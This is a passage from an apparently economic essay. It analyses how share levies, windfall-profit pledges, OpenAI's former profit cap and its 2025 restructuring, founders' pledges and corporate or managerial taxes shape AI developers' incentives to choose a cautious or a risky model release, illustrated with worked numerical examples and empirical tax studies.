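An expected second levy can also make a developer hurry. Suppose the fast release would happen before the levy and the careful one after it. The private owners expect $28 million from the fast release if they pay the profit out to themselves before the levy, but only 49% of $40 million, or $19.6 million, from the careful one. The timing of the payout matters because a levy on shares also takes part of any past profit still held by the company. The owners therefore have a reason both to release early and to pay out the profit before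 the levy. The first levy can have the same effect if companies expect it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the tax apply retroactively to deal with avoidance.

They want only one levy for a different reason. Even a low rate, applied every year, would eventually give the public control. At 5% a year, the public would own more than half of a company after 14 years. But a promise to stop after one levy is hard to make believable, because no Congress can bind the next, and voters who had got used to an annual payment might well want a bigger one.

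Sanders's bill would also keep taking shares after the first transfer, although his office calls it a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this includes shares for employees. Without this rule, a company could issue shares until the fund no longer had half the votes, but the rule makes new shares a very expensive way to raise money.

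Suppose a company is worth $900 million after the first levy, so the private owners' half is worth $450 million. It wants to sell $100 million of new shares to pay for a project worth $130 million. Without the rule, the company would then be worth $1,030 million. The new investors would own $100 million of it, and the original private owners would own half of the remaining $930 million, or $465 million. Under the rule, the Treasury also gets $100 million of shares free, which leaves $830 million for the earlier shareholders. The private owners' half is then worth $415 million, so they lose $35 million even though the project is worth more than it costs. They would agree to the sale only if the project were worth at least $200 million, twice its cost.

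Borrowing would avoid the problem, because the bill taxes only shares and partnership interests. But a developer that borrowed more would put less of its owners' money at risk for each dollar it spent, and limited liability encourages gambling when owners have less to lose. A rule meant to protect the public's votes could therefore make the fast release more attractive, even though the shares themselves favour neither option. If the fund instead paid for its half of each new issue, as other investors do, it could keep its votes without discouraging the sale, but it would need cash to do so.

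### A company with $190 million in sales

Even if Congress promises not to repeat the levy, companies that are still small or don't exist yet could still face it in the future. Suppose a developer has $190 million a year in AI sales and is worth $4 billion. If its sales grow to $210 million and its value to $4.4 billion, it has to hand over half its shares, leaving the owners with $2.2 billion. Growth would make them better off only if the company became worth more than $8 billion.

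So a company just below the threshold has a strong reason to stay there. It might turn customers away, delay a release, or use its models for its own research instead of selling access to them. Splitting itself in two wouldn't help, since the bill counts companies under common control as one. But it might avoid the levy by selling itself to a larger developer that had already paid. The buyer could pay cash and absorb the business without issuing any shares. Under the bill as drafted, it seems no further levy would be due, and the founders would get the full $4 billion. A tax meant to spread the ownership of AI could therefore leave fewer companies in the industry, unless competition authorities blocked the purchases.

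The $200 million sales threshold would not matter to companies with no hope of reaching it, and those already far above it could not get back below it. But more than a few companies may be near it. The American Action Forum expects it to apply well beyond the leading developers. Because the threshold is based on sales rather than profit, a company could lose money every year and still owe half its shares.

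The threshold also changes the decision to start a company. In the earlier example, ten developers each spend $100 million on a long shot, and one ends up with $1.1 billion. If the winner's sales pass the threshold, its investors keep $550 million. The state gives the nine losers nothing, so the ten together spend $1 billion and get back $550 million, an average loss of $45 million. For a start-up, this levy resembles the charity's claim on profit above $60 million, because the public collects only if the company does very well. It would discourage long shots, including safe and useful ones, and favour modest plans that keep a company small.

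Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest exempting firms with little revenue, but they also mention graduated rates, which could avoid a sudden jump in the levy when a firm loses its exemption. If the levy rose gradually from nothing at $200 million of sales to 50% at, say, $2 billion, no single sale would cost a company half its value. But a company between those thresholds would owe a little more as it grew, which would bring back some of the problems of repeated levies.

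### Where the cash and the control would come from

Avi-Yonah broadly favours public shares in AI companies but doubts that they would bring in much money. AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to get cash. Each sale would reduce its holding, perhaps eventually to nothing. Under Sanders's bill, payouts to the public may not require the fund to sell shares, but the bill doesn't say where else $350 billion a year would come from. If it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. That is a lot for the industry to pay in a year when OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion, even though the industry includes some very profitable chip makers.

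Bearer-Friend and Polcz have given two answers. In their article, the fund doesn't trade its shares but can borrow against them. In their later piece for the LPE Project, they write that a fund with half the shares could sell some regularly without losing influence. That seems optimistic, because a fund that sold 5% of its holding every year would lose its power to block decisions with the first sale and would go from 50% of the company to 30% in ten years. But Avi-Yonah's worry about the money may be overstated, since the fund would be worth more each year despite the sales if share prices rose by more than 5% a year. Borrowing would let the fund keep its votes, but its debts would give it a new reason to vote against a delay that might lower the share price.

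If a company buys back 5% of each shareholder's shares, the fund gets cash and still owns the same percentage of the company. Baker's scheme relies on such buybacks, but they work only for companies with cash to spare. Avi-Yonah considers the other ways to get money out of a growing developer unattractive. The government could force the company to pay a dividend, or it could take more shares each year as a tax. He finds the share tax strange in years without profits, and it could dilute the private owners' stakes to nothing.

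Avi-Yonah also objects that an ordinary minority stake is too weak to let the government regulate AI companies, which he thinks is the best reason for it to hold shares in them. He would give the government a golden share, a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions however few other shares it has. Britain has used golden shares to keep some control over privatized utilities, and the American government has one in U.S. Steel. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose only limited governance rights. Sanders's 50% stake would give much more control, but the fund would keep its veto only as long as it kept its shares.

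A golden share could also give the state a veto over releases without a claim on the profits, so the state would lose nothing on its shares by asking for another month of tests. It would still have reasons to approve releases, such as tax revenue or a wish to stay ahead of China. Avi-Yonah points out that owning part of an AI company also exposes politicians to blame, since voters may ask why the government didn't prevent a disaster there. He thinks this could put politicians off investing. Once they had a veto, the same fear would give them a reason to use it, although it might also tempt them to play down early signs of trouble.

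## The case for pledges and profit caps

A company can pledge part of its profits whenever its directors choose, whereas a tax, a levy on shares or a golden share needs a government willing to act. The pledged money can go to people in countries that could never tax the company. Supporters of pledges also argue that a company will give up profits more readily while they are distant and improbable than once it expects them.

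### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed proposal. A company that signed would agree to donate part of its profits if they ever became larger than any company has earned before. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a year's profit before income tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. They prefer this to a fixed sum in dollars because a profit that looks enormous now might be ordinary in an economy that AI had made several times larger.

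They offer a set of rates as an illustration, not as a firm proposal:

| Part of the year's profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, as with income tax. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly its present level, and a company earns $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the last $800 billion:

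$10.8 billion + $160 billion = $170.8 billion,

or about 8.5% of its profit. If world output were $268 trillion, the forecast for 2060 that O'Keefe and colleagues use, the same profit would not reach the 20% band and the company would owe only about $17 billion.

In 2020, "The Windfall Clause" identified one company, the Saudi state oil producer Aramco, with profits large enough for the 1% band, and found none in history that would have reached the 20% band. The 1% band is partly for practice, since small early payments would get the company and the recipient used to the arrangement. They would also help show a court that the company had meant to be bound. Because the total owed rises smoothly, earning more would never leave a company poorer, whereas passing the $200 million sales threshold in Sanders's bill could.

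### Why the promise is cheap today

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing would have cost a company in 2019. They suppose it had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. They take 10% off those payments for each year of waiting, which reduces their total value to about $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The more usual way to discount, dividing by 1.1 for each year, would give about $1.08 billion, still a small sum for a large technology company.

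The estimated cost depends much more on the odds and timing of the profits than on the method. If the company had a 5% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, their method would put the cost at about $85 billion, a tenth of investors' valuation of OpenAI in March. O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, so they call the project time-sensitive. They add that signing is, if anything, evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon.

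Their legal argument also depends on the low expected cost. Directors have to act in the company's interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ask whether a corporate donation is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from the options before tax, but they were worth far less when the directors granted them.

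The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, the body that receives the money. If the distributor took on duties in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, it would be an ordinary binding contract. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing back. The contract would cover subsidiaries to make it harder to hide profit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and might defeat the contract in court or pressure the people who enforce it.

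In return, the company might get goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government would expropriate it. These benefits would start at once, but the payments might never fall due. The clause might also make rivals a little less desperate to win, if they expected to receive some of the winner's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues don't present the clause as a replacement for taxation, and would let a well-designed global tax supersede it. They also say they are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

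In the comments on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, a former equity analyst who posts as Larks points out that a company could sign the pledge while its expected cost was low and later have much less reason to invest. In Larks's example, an investment earns 20% before tax. After a corporate tax of about 25% and a pledge of 50%, the owners keep 5%, and most would not invest for that. But the 50% rate applies only to profit above a tenth of world output, which O'Keefe and colleagues find hard to imagine any company earning. At the pledge's 20% rate, the same investment would return 11%. O'Keefe's side conceded in reply that the pledge would discourage some innovation. They compared it to a fuel tax that pays for roads. Profit doesn't measure harm, they argued, but the kind of AI that earns a windfall will probably bring serious dangers.

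### Careful owners and an eager recipient

In the earlier example, a charity's claim to a fifth of profit above $60 million was too small to change the minds of owners with little to lose. Suppose the developer instead pledges half of all profit above $60 million. The recipient gets nothing from the careful release. If the fast release succeeds, $40 million of the profit is above the threshold, so the recipient gets $20 million and the developer keeps $80 million. If it fails, the recipient again gets nothing. The fast release is therefore worth

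½ × $80 million + ½ × (−$20 million) = $30 million to the developer, and

½ × $20 million + ½ × $0 = $10 million to the recipient.

The developer now prefers the careful release by $10 million, and the recipient prefers the fast one by the same amount. A profit cap that hands over everything above $60 million makes both preferences stronger:

| Average value, $ million | Developer, careful | Developer, fast | Recipient, careful | Recipient, fast | Chance of success at which the developer would switch to the fast release |
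|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half of profit above $60 million | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60% |
| All profit above $60 million | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 75% |

Half is also enough to persuade owners with only $5 million at stake. The fast release is worth $37.5 million to them, less than the $40 million they can get for certain.

Society's threshold, counting the external harm, was a two in three chance of success. Pledging half leaves the developer slightly too willing to gamble, and the full cap makes it slightly too careful. Pledging three-quarters would match society's threshold, but only with the numbers in this example. A pledge depends on profit alone, so it would discourage a risky product that could hurt nobody as much as one that could cause harm.

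The recipient prefers the fast release whatever its chance of success. If that chance were one in ten, the release would lose $8 million on average, not counting the external harm, but the recipient would still expect to gain $2 million. This hardly matters if the recipient is a charity with no say in the company. But a foundation that controls the company and also owns the excess has a financial reason to choose the gamble and the final say over the release, even though the company's investors have a reason to be careful.

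Such a foundation may care about more than its income. If it treated the $60 million of harm as its own loss, it would want a 75% chance of success before approving the fast release, which is stricter than society's threshold. So the arrangement's safety depends on the foundation's commitment to its mission, and its financial incentives work against that commitment.

### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI had an arrangement of this kind from 2019 to 2025. It began as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a company to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff. The company capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion in total (OpenAI, 2019). Anything beyond the investors' and employees' caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated each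 investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

OpenAI's rules limited its directors' financial conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might clash with the mission. But the nonprofit itself still stood to collect any returns above the cap. The mission was meant to protect the public from that interest, and investors had to accept that it could come before their returns. The conflict was also remote at first, since capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment could affect only decisions that might make the company enormously valuable.

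The terms changed over time. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the 100-times round, and Fortune (2019) noted that later investors would have different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online summary of public information, Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investment. The summary also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in just under four years, and a cap of 100 times becomes one of more than 600 times in ten. A rising cap gives investors a reason to wait for their money, whereas those who expect to reach a fixed cap gain nothing by waiting and want their money as early as possible. But a cap that grows faster than most investments may never limit investors' returns.

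The nonprofit was also due to be paid last. Fortune (2024) reported in August that 75% of OpenAI's profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its $13 billion investment.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Current and former employees and other investors hold 47%. Microsoft got about 27% and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year to reach that level, and the Foundation would receive more shares the further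 the price rose above it.

As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of ten times their investment, so they could take out at most $100 billion. If the company paid out $50 billion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $13 billion with 26% of the shares. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion under the cap but only $260 billion with the shares, plus whatever the warrant added. The cap is better for the nonprofit whenever the total exceeds about $135 billion. By moving from the cap to shares, the nonprofit gained a portion of modest payouts but gave up much of its claim on the extremely large ones that the cap was meant for.

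The restructuring also changed each side's incentives. Because ordinary shares favour neither release, the Foundation's stake no longer gives it a financial reason to prefer the gamble, and investors without a cap no longer have one to avoid it. The Foundation's incentives probably matter more, because it appoints all the company's directors and its safety committee can halt a model's release.

The warrant restores some of the old incentive, since it pays only if the company has a very large success. In its tax filing for the end of 2025, the Foundation reported $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, about 16% of the Foundation's holding gains value when the company's future becomes more uncertain.

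The Foundation also has a more ordinary interest in the share price. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, but in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI risks. OpenAI is unlikely to pay large dividends while still raising capital, so the Foundation, like Sanders's fund, would probably have to sell shares or borrow against them to fund this.

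### When the company needs money

OpenAI gave up the cap while it was trying to raise money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring that removed the cap, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

Investors have reason to set such a condition, because a cap can make a risky project lose them money on average. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for a project that has a one in ten chance of returning $150 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. The average return is $15 billion, so investors would fund it without a cap. If their returns were capped at five times their investment, they would receive at most $50 billion, or $5 billion on average, and would refuse. They would need a cap of at least ten times their investment to break even on average.

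The recipient might well agree to raise the cap. If the project goes ahead with a cap of ten times, the recipient gets the last $50 billion in the good case, or $5 billion on average. If the recipient insists on five times, the project doesn't go ahead and the recipient gets nothing. The recipient is the organization that could enforce the pledge, yet it can gain by weakening it. A Windfall Clause would have the same problem, since the company and the distributor could agree to change their contract.

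OpenAI did not obviously break its word. Its 2019 announcement had warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and the nonprofit's board approved the new structure unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor writes that OpenAI talked with them for nearly a year and made several changes as a result. An official who gets none of the new money is better placed to defend a pledge than a recipient who depends on the company's survival.

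OpenAI's profit caps lasted more than six years, and Microsoft committed $13 billion while they were in force, so OpenAI's history doesn't show that pledges drive investors away either. It suggests that a pledge is most at risk when the developer needs more capital than its existing backers will provide on the old terms, and AI developers have needed more capital almost every year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed at the end of March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so investors are still setting conditions, and this one could give OpenAI a reason to hurry. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for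 a stock market listing in June but had not decided when to go ahead.

Raising capital can also dilute a recipient's ordinary shares. If the $852 billion valuation includes the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, the round would eventually reduce a 26% stake to about 22%. But the company would be richer, and nobody would have had to rewrite the Foundation's rights.

### Would investors choose a company without a pledge?

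O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the worry that investors will prefer companies that have made no pledge, leaving more public-spirited developers behind. Part of the answer is that investors can pay less for the shares. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion after raising $10 billion, and a pledge lowers that to $95 billion. To raise the same $10 billion, the company has to sell 10.5% of itself instead of 10%. The existing owners bear this cost, which is small while a windfall is unlikely. It grows as a windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the company may need the most money.

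O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the company could pay the pledge in shares instead of cash, then sell new investors preferred shares that entitle them to be paid from the windfall before the distributor. Larks is not convinced, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell $1 billion of new shares to pay it, and a company that owes shares can use cash to buy the same number back. The form of payment therefore makes little difference to the other owners. Being paid first helps mainly when there isn't enough money for everyone, but the clause takes effect only when there is more than enough.

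New investors would benefit if their shares were exempt from the pledge. Larks gives the example of a company with 80 shares that carry a 50% pledge. If it sells ten exempt shares, the most it can owe falls from 50% of profit to 44.4%. The company could keep selling exempt shares until the pledge covered almost nothing, then buy back the few that still carried it. O'Keefe's side answered that the best option is probably to create a special class of shares on the day the pledge is signed, ranked below all the others and worth little at first, and to hold them in trust for the distributor. Later investors would still bear some of the pledge's cost, but they would know about it when they agreed on a price. A company would also probably find it harder to cancel shares that a trust already holds than to renegotiate a payment that isn't yet due.

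OpenAI's warrant resembles another version that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, in which a company must issue shares to a nonprofit once its value passes a set level. The warrant could dilute everyone who invested in 2026, and they still agreed to put in $122 billion. They might have paid a higher price without it, but investors will evidently accept a pledge in this form when the threshold is far enough away.

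### Founders' pledges

Anthropic's best-known pledge is a personal one by its founders. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that they had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) confirmed in June that the pledge covers all seven co-founders.

Unlike a company's pledge, which reduces what every shareholder can earn, a founder's pledge reduces only what the founder keeps. Investors have no reason to demand that Amodei withdraw his promise before they put money into Anthropic, so a personal pledge avoids the pressure that OpenAI's cap came under. But it also covers much less of the company's value. If the seven founders together owned a tenth of Anthropic, 80% of their holding would be 8% of the company, and that percentage would shrink as Anthropic sold new shares to others.

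A personal pledge is often harder to enforce, too. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, with Founders Pledge, which legally commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed a similarly binding pledge, they could change their minds and nobody could sue them for it.

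The effect on risk also differs. Someone who gives away 80% of their wealth keeps a fifth of each gain and bears a fifth of each loss, so the pledge gives them no reason to prefer either release. It might still make a founder bolder, because a person with several billion dollars has little private use for another billion, and so little reason to gamble for it, but a charity could spend that billion almost as usefully as the one before. A founder who cares mainly about what the donations will achieve may therefore be more willing to risk the company than one who wants to stay rich, unless they give equal weight to the people a failed release would hurt.

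## Do profit taxes make companies take less commercial risk?

A profit tax reduces the owners' gains and losses in the same proportion if the state shares in both, just as a founder's pledge to give away most of their wealth does for the founder. In *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944), Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued that such a tax can lead cautious investors to take more risk.

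In a simple example, an investor puts $100 into a venture that will either gain $30 or lose $10, and doesn't want to risk more. The state then introduces a 30% profit tax and refunds 30% of any loss, so the same stake now gains $21 or loses $7. If the investor raises the stake to about $143, they again stand to gain $30 or lose $10 after tax. They bear the same risk as before but have 43% more money in the venture, and the treasury bears the extra risk.

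If the state refunds nothing, the $100 stake either gains $21 or still loses $10, and the investor may well invest less. Many tax systems fall between these two cases. Osswald and Sureth-Sloane (2018) explain in *Do country risk factors attenuate the effect of taxes on corporate risk-taking?* that when the state shares only part of the losses, a low tax may still encourage risk-taking, while a tax above some critical rate discourages it.

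### The two releases under a 30% tax

A risk-neutral developer gains nothing from sharing risk with the state. It cares only whether the tax treats gains and losses alike. Ljungqvist and colleagues apply a 30% tax to the two projects that became the careful and the fast release. The developer keeps $28 million of the $40 million from the careful release. If the state refunds nothing on losses, the fast release is worth

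½ × $70 million + ½ × (−$20 million) = $25 million,

so the developer prefers the careful one. If the state refunds 30% of losses, a failure costs the developer only $14 million. The fast release is then worth $28 million too, and the developer is indifferent again.

The treasury's position is the reverse. Without refunds it collects $12 million from the careful release, and either $30 million or nothing from the fast one, which averages $15 million:

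| Average value, $ million | Developer, careful | Developer, fast | Treasury, careful | Treasury, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% tax, no refund on losses | 28 | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| 30% tax, full refund on losses | 28 | 28 | 12 | 12 |

The fast release would benefit the treasury if its chance of success was above 40%, but it would benefit the developer only if that chance was above about 53%.

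Without the tax, the developer's threshold was 50%, so a 30% tax doesn't change its behaviour much. Society's threshold, counting the external harm, was about 67%. To raise the developer's threshold to that level, the state would have to tax profits at 75% and refund nothing. The 30% tax also wouldn't change the decision of owners who can lose only $5 million, since the fast release would still be worth $32.5 million to them.

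Tax rules usually let a company deduct a loss from other years' profits instead of refunding part of the loss. With a carryback, the company deducts the loss from earlier profits and gets back some of the tax it paid on them. With a carryforward, it deducts the loss from later profits, so it has to wait, and it gets nothing if it never makes those profits.

### What companies did when American states changed their taxes

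Ljungqvist and colleagues tested the prediction on 40 increases and 73 cuts in American states' corporate tax rates between 1990 and 2011. State taxes change often and at different times, so there are unaffected companies to compare with the affected ones, whereas a federal change affects nearly every company at once. When Pennsylvania raised its top rate from 8.5% to 12.25% in 1991, for example, the researchers could compare companies based there with companies in the same industry in New York, which had no tax change that year. They attribute the difference in how the two groups' risk changed to the tax.

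They measured risk by how much a company's quarterly operating profit, as a percentage of its assets, varied over three years. They used profit before interest and tax so that changes in borrowing wouldn't affect the result. The sample covered about 8,000 listed companies outside finance and utilities.

After the average tax increase of 1.36 percentage points, earnings volatility fell by 2.6% relative to the comparison companies. For a company with the sample's average volatility, that is a drop from 6.8% of assets to about 6.6%. The effect was small but lasted, reaching 4.8% over six years. It was 25% to 60% larger when the researchers allowed for the taxes companies pay in other states. The results were much the same when they compared companies only with those in neighbouring states, which probably had similar local economies. The researchers found no sign that companies were just smoothing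 their reported earnings.

The clearest change was in the operating cycle, roughly the time between paying suppliers and collecting money from customers. Companies shortened it from an average of about 84 days by 1.7 days for each percentage point of tax increase, and nearly half of the reduction came from holding inventory for less time. They didn't cut their research spending, but in the next few years sales became less sensitive to it. Ljungqvist and colleagues take this as a sign of safer research, such as improving an existing product instead of inventing a new one. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, and research that had become less productive might produce the same pattern. For an AI developer, safer research might mean making a cheaper version of a current model instead of starting a much larger training run.

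Tax cuts did not, on average, make companies take more risk. Ljungqvist and colleagues think conditions in loan contracts kept them from doing so. Companies with little debt increased their risk by 6% to 7% for each percentage point of tax cut, while companies with a lot of debt did not.

The loss rules mattered roughly as Domar and Musgrave would expect. In states that allowed no carrybacks and at most ten years of carryforwards, a one-percentage-point tax increase reduced volatility by 2.6%. In states with more generous rules, the estimated reduction was 1.0%, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on only one of the study's two measures of risk. But companies also took less risk when states shortened the carryback period, even if the tax rate stayed the same.

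### Evidence from loss rules in other countries

*Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Langenmayr and Lester, 2017) compared listed companies in the United States and 16 Western European countries from 1998 to 2009. Where the law let companies carry losses back one year further, the average company's earnings were 11.6% more volatile. An extra year of carryforward was associated with only 2.4% more volatility, and that link disappeared after controlling for the quality of each country's regulation and legal institutions. This makes sense if companies value an immediate refund of past taxes much more than a deduction from future profits that they may never use.

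Countries differ in many other ways, so Langenmayr and Lester also studied what happened when countries changed their rules. After Germany and the Netherlands shortened the periods over which companies could use losses, risk at companies there fell by 23% relative to similar companies elsewhere. Denmark, France, Norway and Spain lengthened their carryforward periods, but the estimated effect depended on how the researchers chose the comparison companies.

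Langenmayr and Lester's results for tax rates are harder to reconcile with the study of American states. Among companies that could expect to recover a loss quickly, a tax rate three percentage points higher went with 13.9% more risk, as Domar and Musgrave predicted for cautious investors. In the state study, companies in states with generous loss rules barely responded to tax increases and, if anything, took less risk. The state study is probably the better guide to the effect of the rate itself, because more than half of Langenmayr and Lester's observations come from American companies, which all have the same tax rate in their data in any one year. Without those companies, their estimate is still positive but about three-quarters smaller.

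Langenmayr and Lester's last test involves companies more like a loss-making AI developer. In August 2011, Spain limited how much taxable profit larger companies could cancel with past losses. Companies with revenue between €20 million and €60 million the year before could cancel only 75% of a year's taxable profit, while smaller companies could still cancel all of it. Companies had no warning of the rule in 2010, so they had no reason to keep that year's revenue below €20 million. Langenmayr and Lester compared companies within about €140,000 of that threshold and found that those just above it took less risk than those just below. They found no such drop at four other revenue levels, or at €20 million in the three years before the change.

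However, the size of the estimate is hard to believe. The gap was 0.14 on a measure of risk whose median among Spanish companies had been 0.03 two years earlier, so a few very volatile companies just below the threshold may account for much of the gap. Companies just above the threshold also had fewer assets, which a new tax rule shouldn't have changed so quickly, although Langenmayr and Lester suggest that taking less risk might have reduced assets. The test is better evidence that limits on loss deductions discourage risk than of the size of the effect.

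The effect of a loss rule on risk-taking also depends on whether companies trust the state to pay. Osswald and Sureth-Sloane studied 64 countries and found that introducing carrybacks was associated with 13.8% more risk-taking in countries with below-average political risk, but with no significant increase in the others. Even in the United States, companies entitled to carrybacks took less risk than similar Canadian companies during the federal budget crises of 2011 to 2013.

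### Taxes on the people who decide

Chief executives' personal taxes can have the opposite effect on risk-taking from a tax on the company. Much of an executive's pay and wealth depends on one company, so they can't ignore its risks as shareholders with many investments can. *The economics of managerial taxes and corporate risk-taking* (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a manager who would earn $4 or $5 from a safe project and $3.25 or $7.75 from a risky one, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The manager judges each project by its average payoff minus 0.3 times its variance, a measure of how spread out the payoffs are. The safe project scores 4.43 and the risky one 3.98, so the manager chooses the safe one.

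A 40% tax on the manager's income reduces the average payoffs by 40%. But it reduces the variance by 64%, because variance grows with the square of the payoffs. The scores become

0.6 × 4.50 − 0.3 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 2.67 for the safe project, and

0.6 × 5.50 − 0.3 × 0.36 × 5.06 = 2.75 for the risky one,

and the manager now prefers the risky project. The tax makes the manager poorer either way, but it removes more of the risk than of the reward.

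When a project fails, the manager gets a smaller bonus and pays less tax, so the state shares the loss without having to refund anything. Armstrong and colleagues found that salary alone put 97% of the chief executives in their sample in the top tax bracket, which means the rate on their last dollar of pay was almost always the same in good and bad years. Managers therefore get something close to the full loss offset that most companies lack.

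In data on about 2,200 American companies from 1996 to 2012, Armstrong and colleagues found that companies spent more on research, relative to their assets, when their managers faced higher tax rates. The link also appeared when they compared the same state or company over time, and they found no such link with the tax rates of people on middle incomes. Companies whose managers faced higher rates had more volatile earnings too. Research spending is a questionable measure of danger for an AI developer, though, since it could include the cost of safety research. (Armstrong and colleagues, like Langenmayr and Lester, cite Ljungqvist and colleagues as finding that higher corporate taxes increase risk, which is the reverse of their result.)

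Higher capital gains taxes, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have raised as a possibility, might affect founders in the same way. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $5 billion would owe tax on nearly the whole amount when selling them. Under a 30% tax, a release that could raise or lower the value of those shares by $1 billion would change the founder's after-tax wealth by only $700 million, so a cautious founder might accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse. Applying the finding to capital gains goes beyond the evidence, because Armstrong and colleagues studied taxes on income.

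### Developers with large past losses

How a profit tax affects an AI developer depends on whether it has profits to tax. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, so it lost about $21 billion. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"; 张, 2026) puts its operating losses at $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3 billion in the second. Together, these are at least as large as the 2025 loss and well above the $14 billion that OpenAI had projected for all of 2026. For the third quarter, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses an adjusted figure, which may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

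Anthropic is much closer to making a profit than it appears from the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 in its stock market listing prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment that reflected Anthropic's own rising value, according to press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Such an accounting adjustment generally doesn't create a loss that a company can deduct from taxable profits.

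In the years that Langenmayr and Lester studied, American companies could normally carry losses back two years and forward 20. A 2017 federal law ended carrybacks for most companies, although Congress briefly restored them during the pandemic. Companies can now carry losses forward indefinitely but can use them to offset only 80% of a later year's taxable income, a limit much like Spain's.

A company with enough past losses therefore pays tax on only a fifth of its profit, which at the federal rate of 21% comes to 4.2% of its total profit. If OpenAI had $40 billion of losses to carry forward and then earned $10 billion a year, it would pay $420 million a year for five years instead of $2.1 billion a year. Its tax losses may differ a good deal from its published losses, because tax law treats some costs differently, including pay in shares.

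Past losses also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer in the example has $100 million in past losses, faces a 30% tax with the 80% limit, and would close if the fast release failed. It keeps $37.6 million from the careful release. With the fast release, it keeps $94 million if it succeeds and loses $20 million if it fails, an average gain of $37 million. The careful release is better by $0.6 million, compared with $3 million without the past losses.

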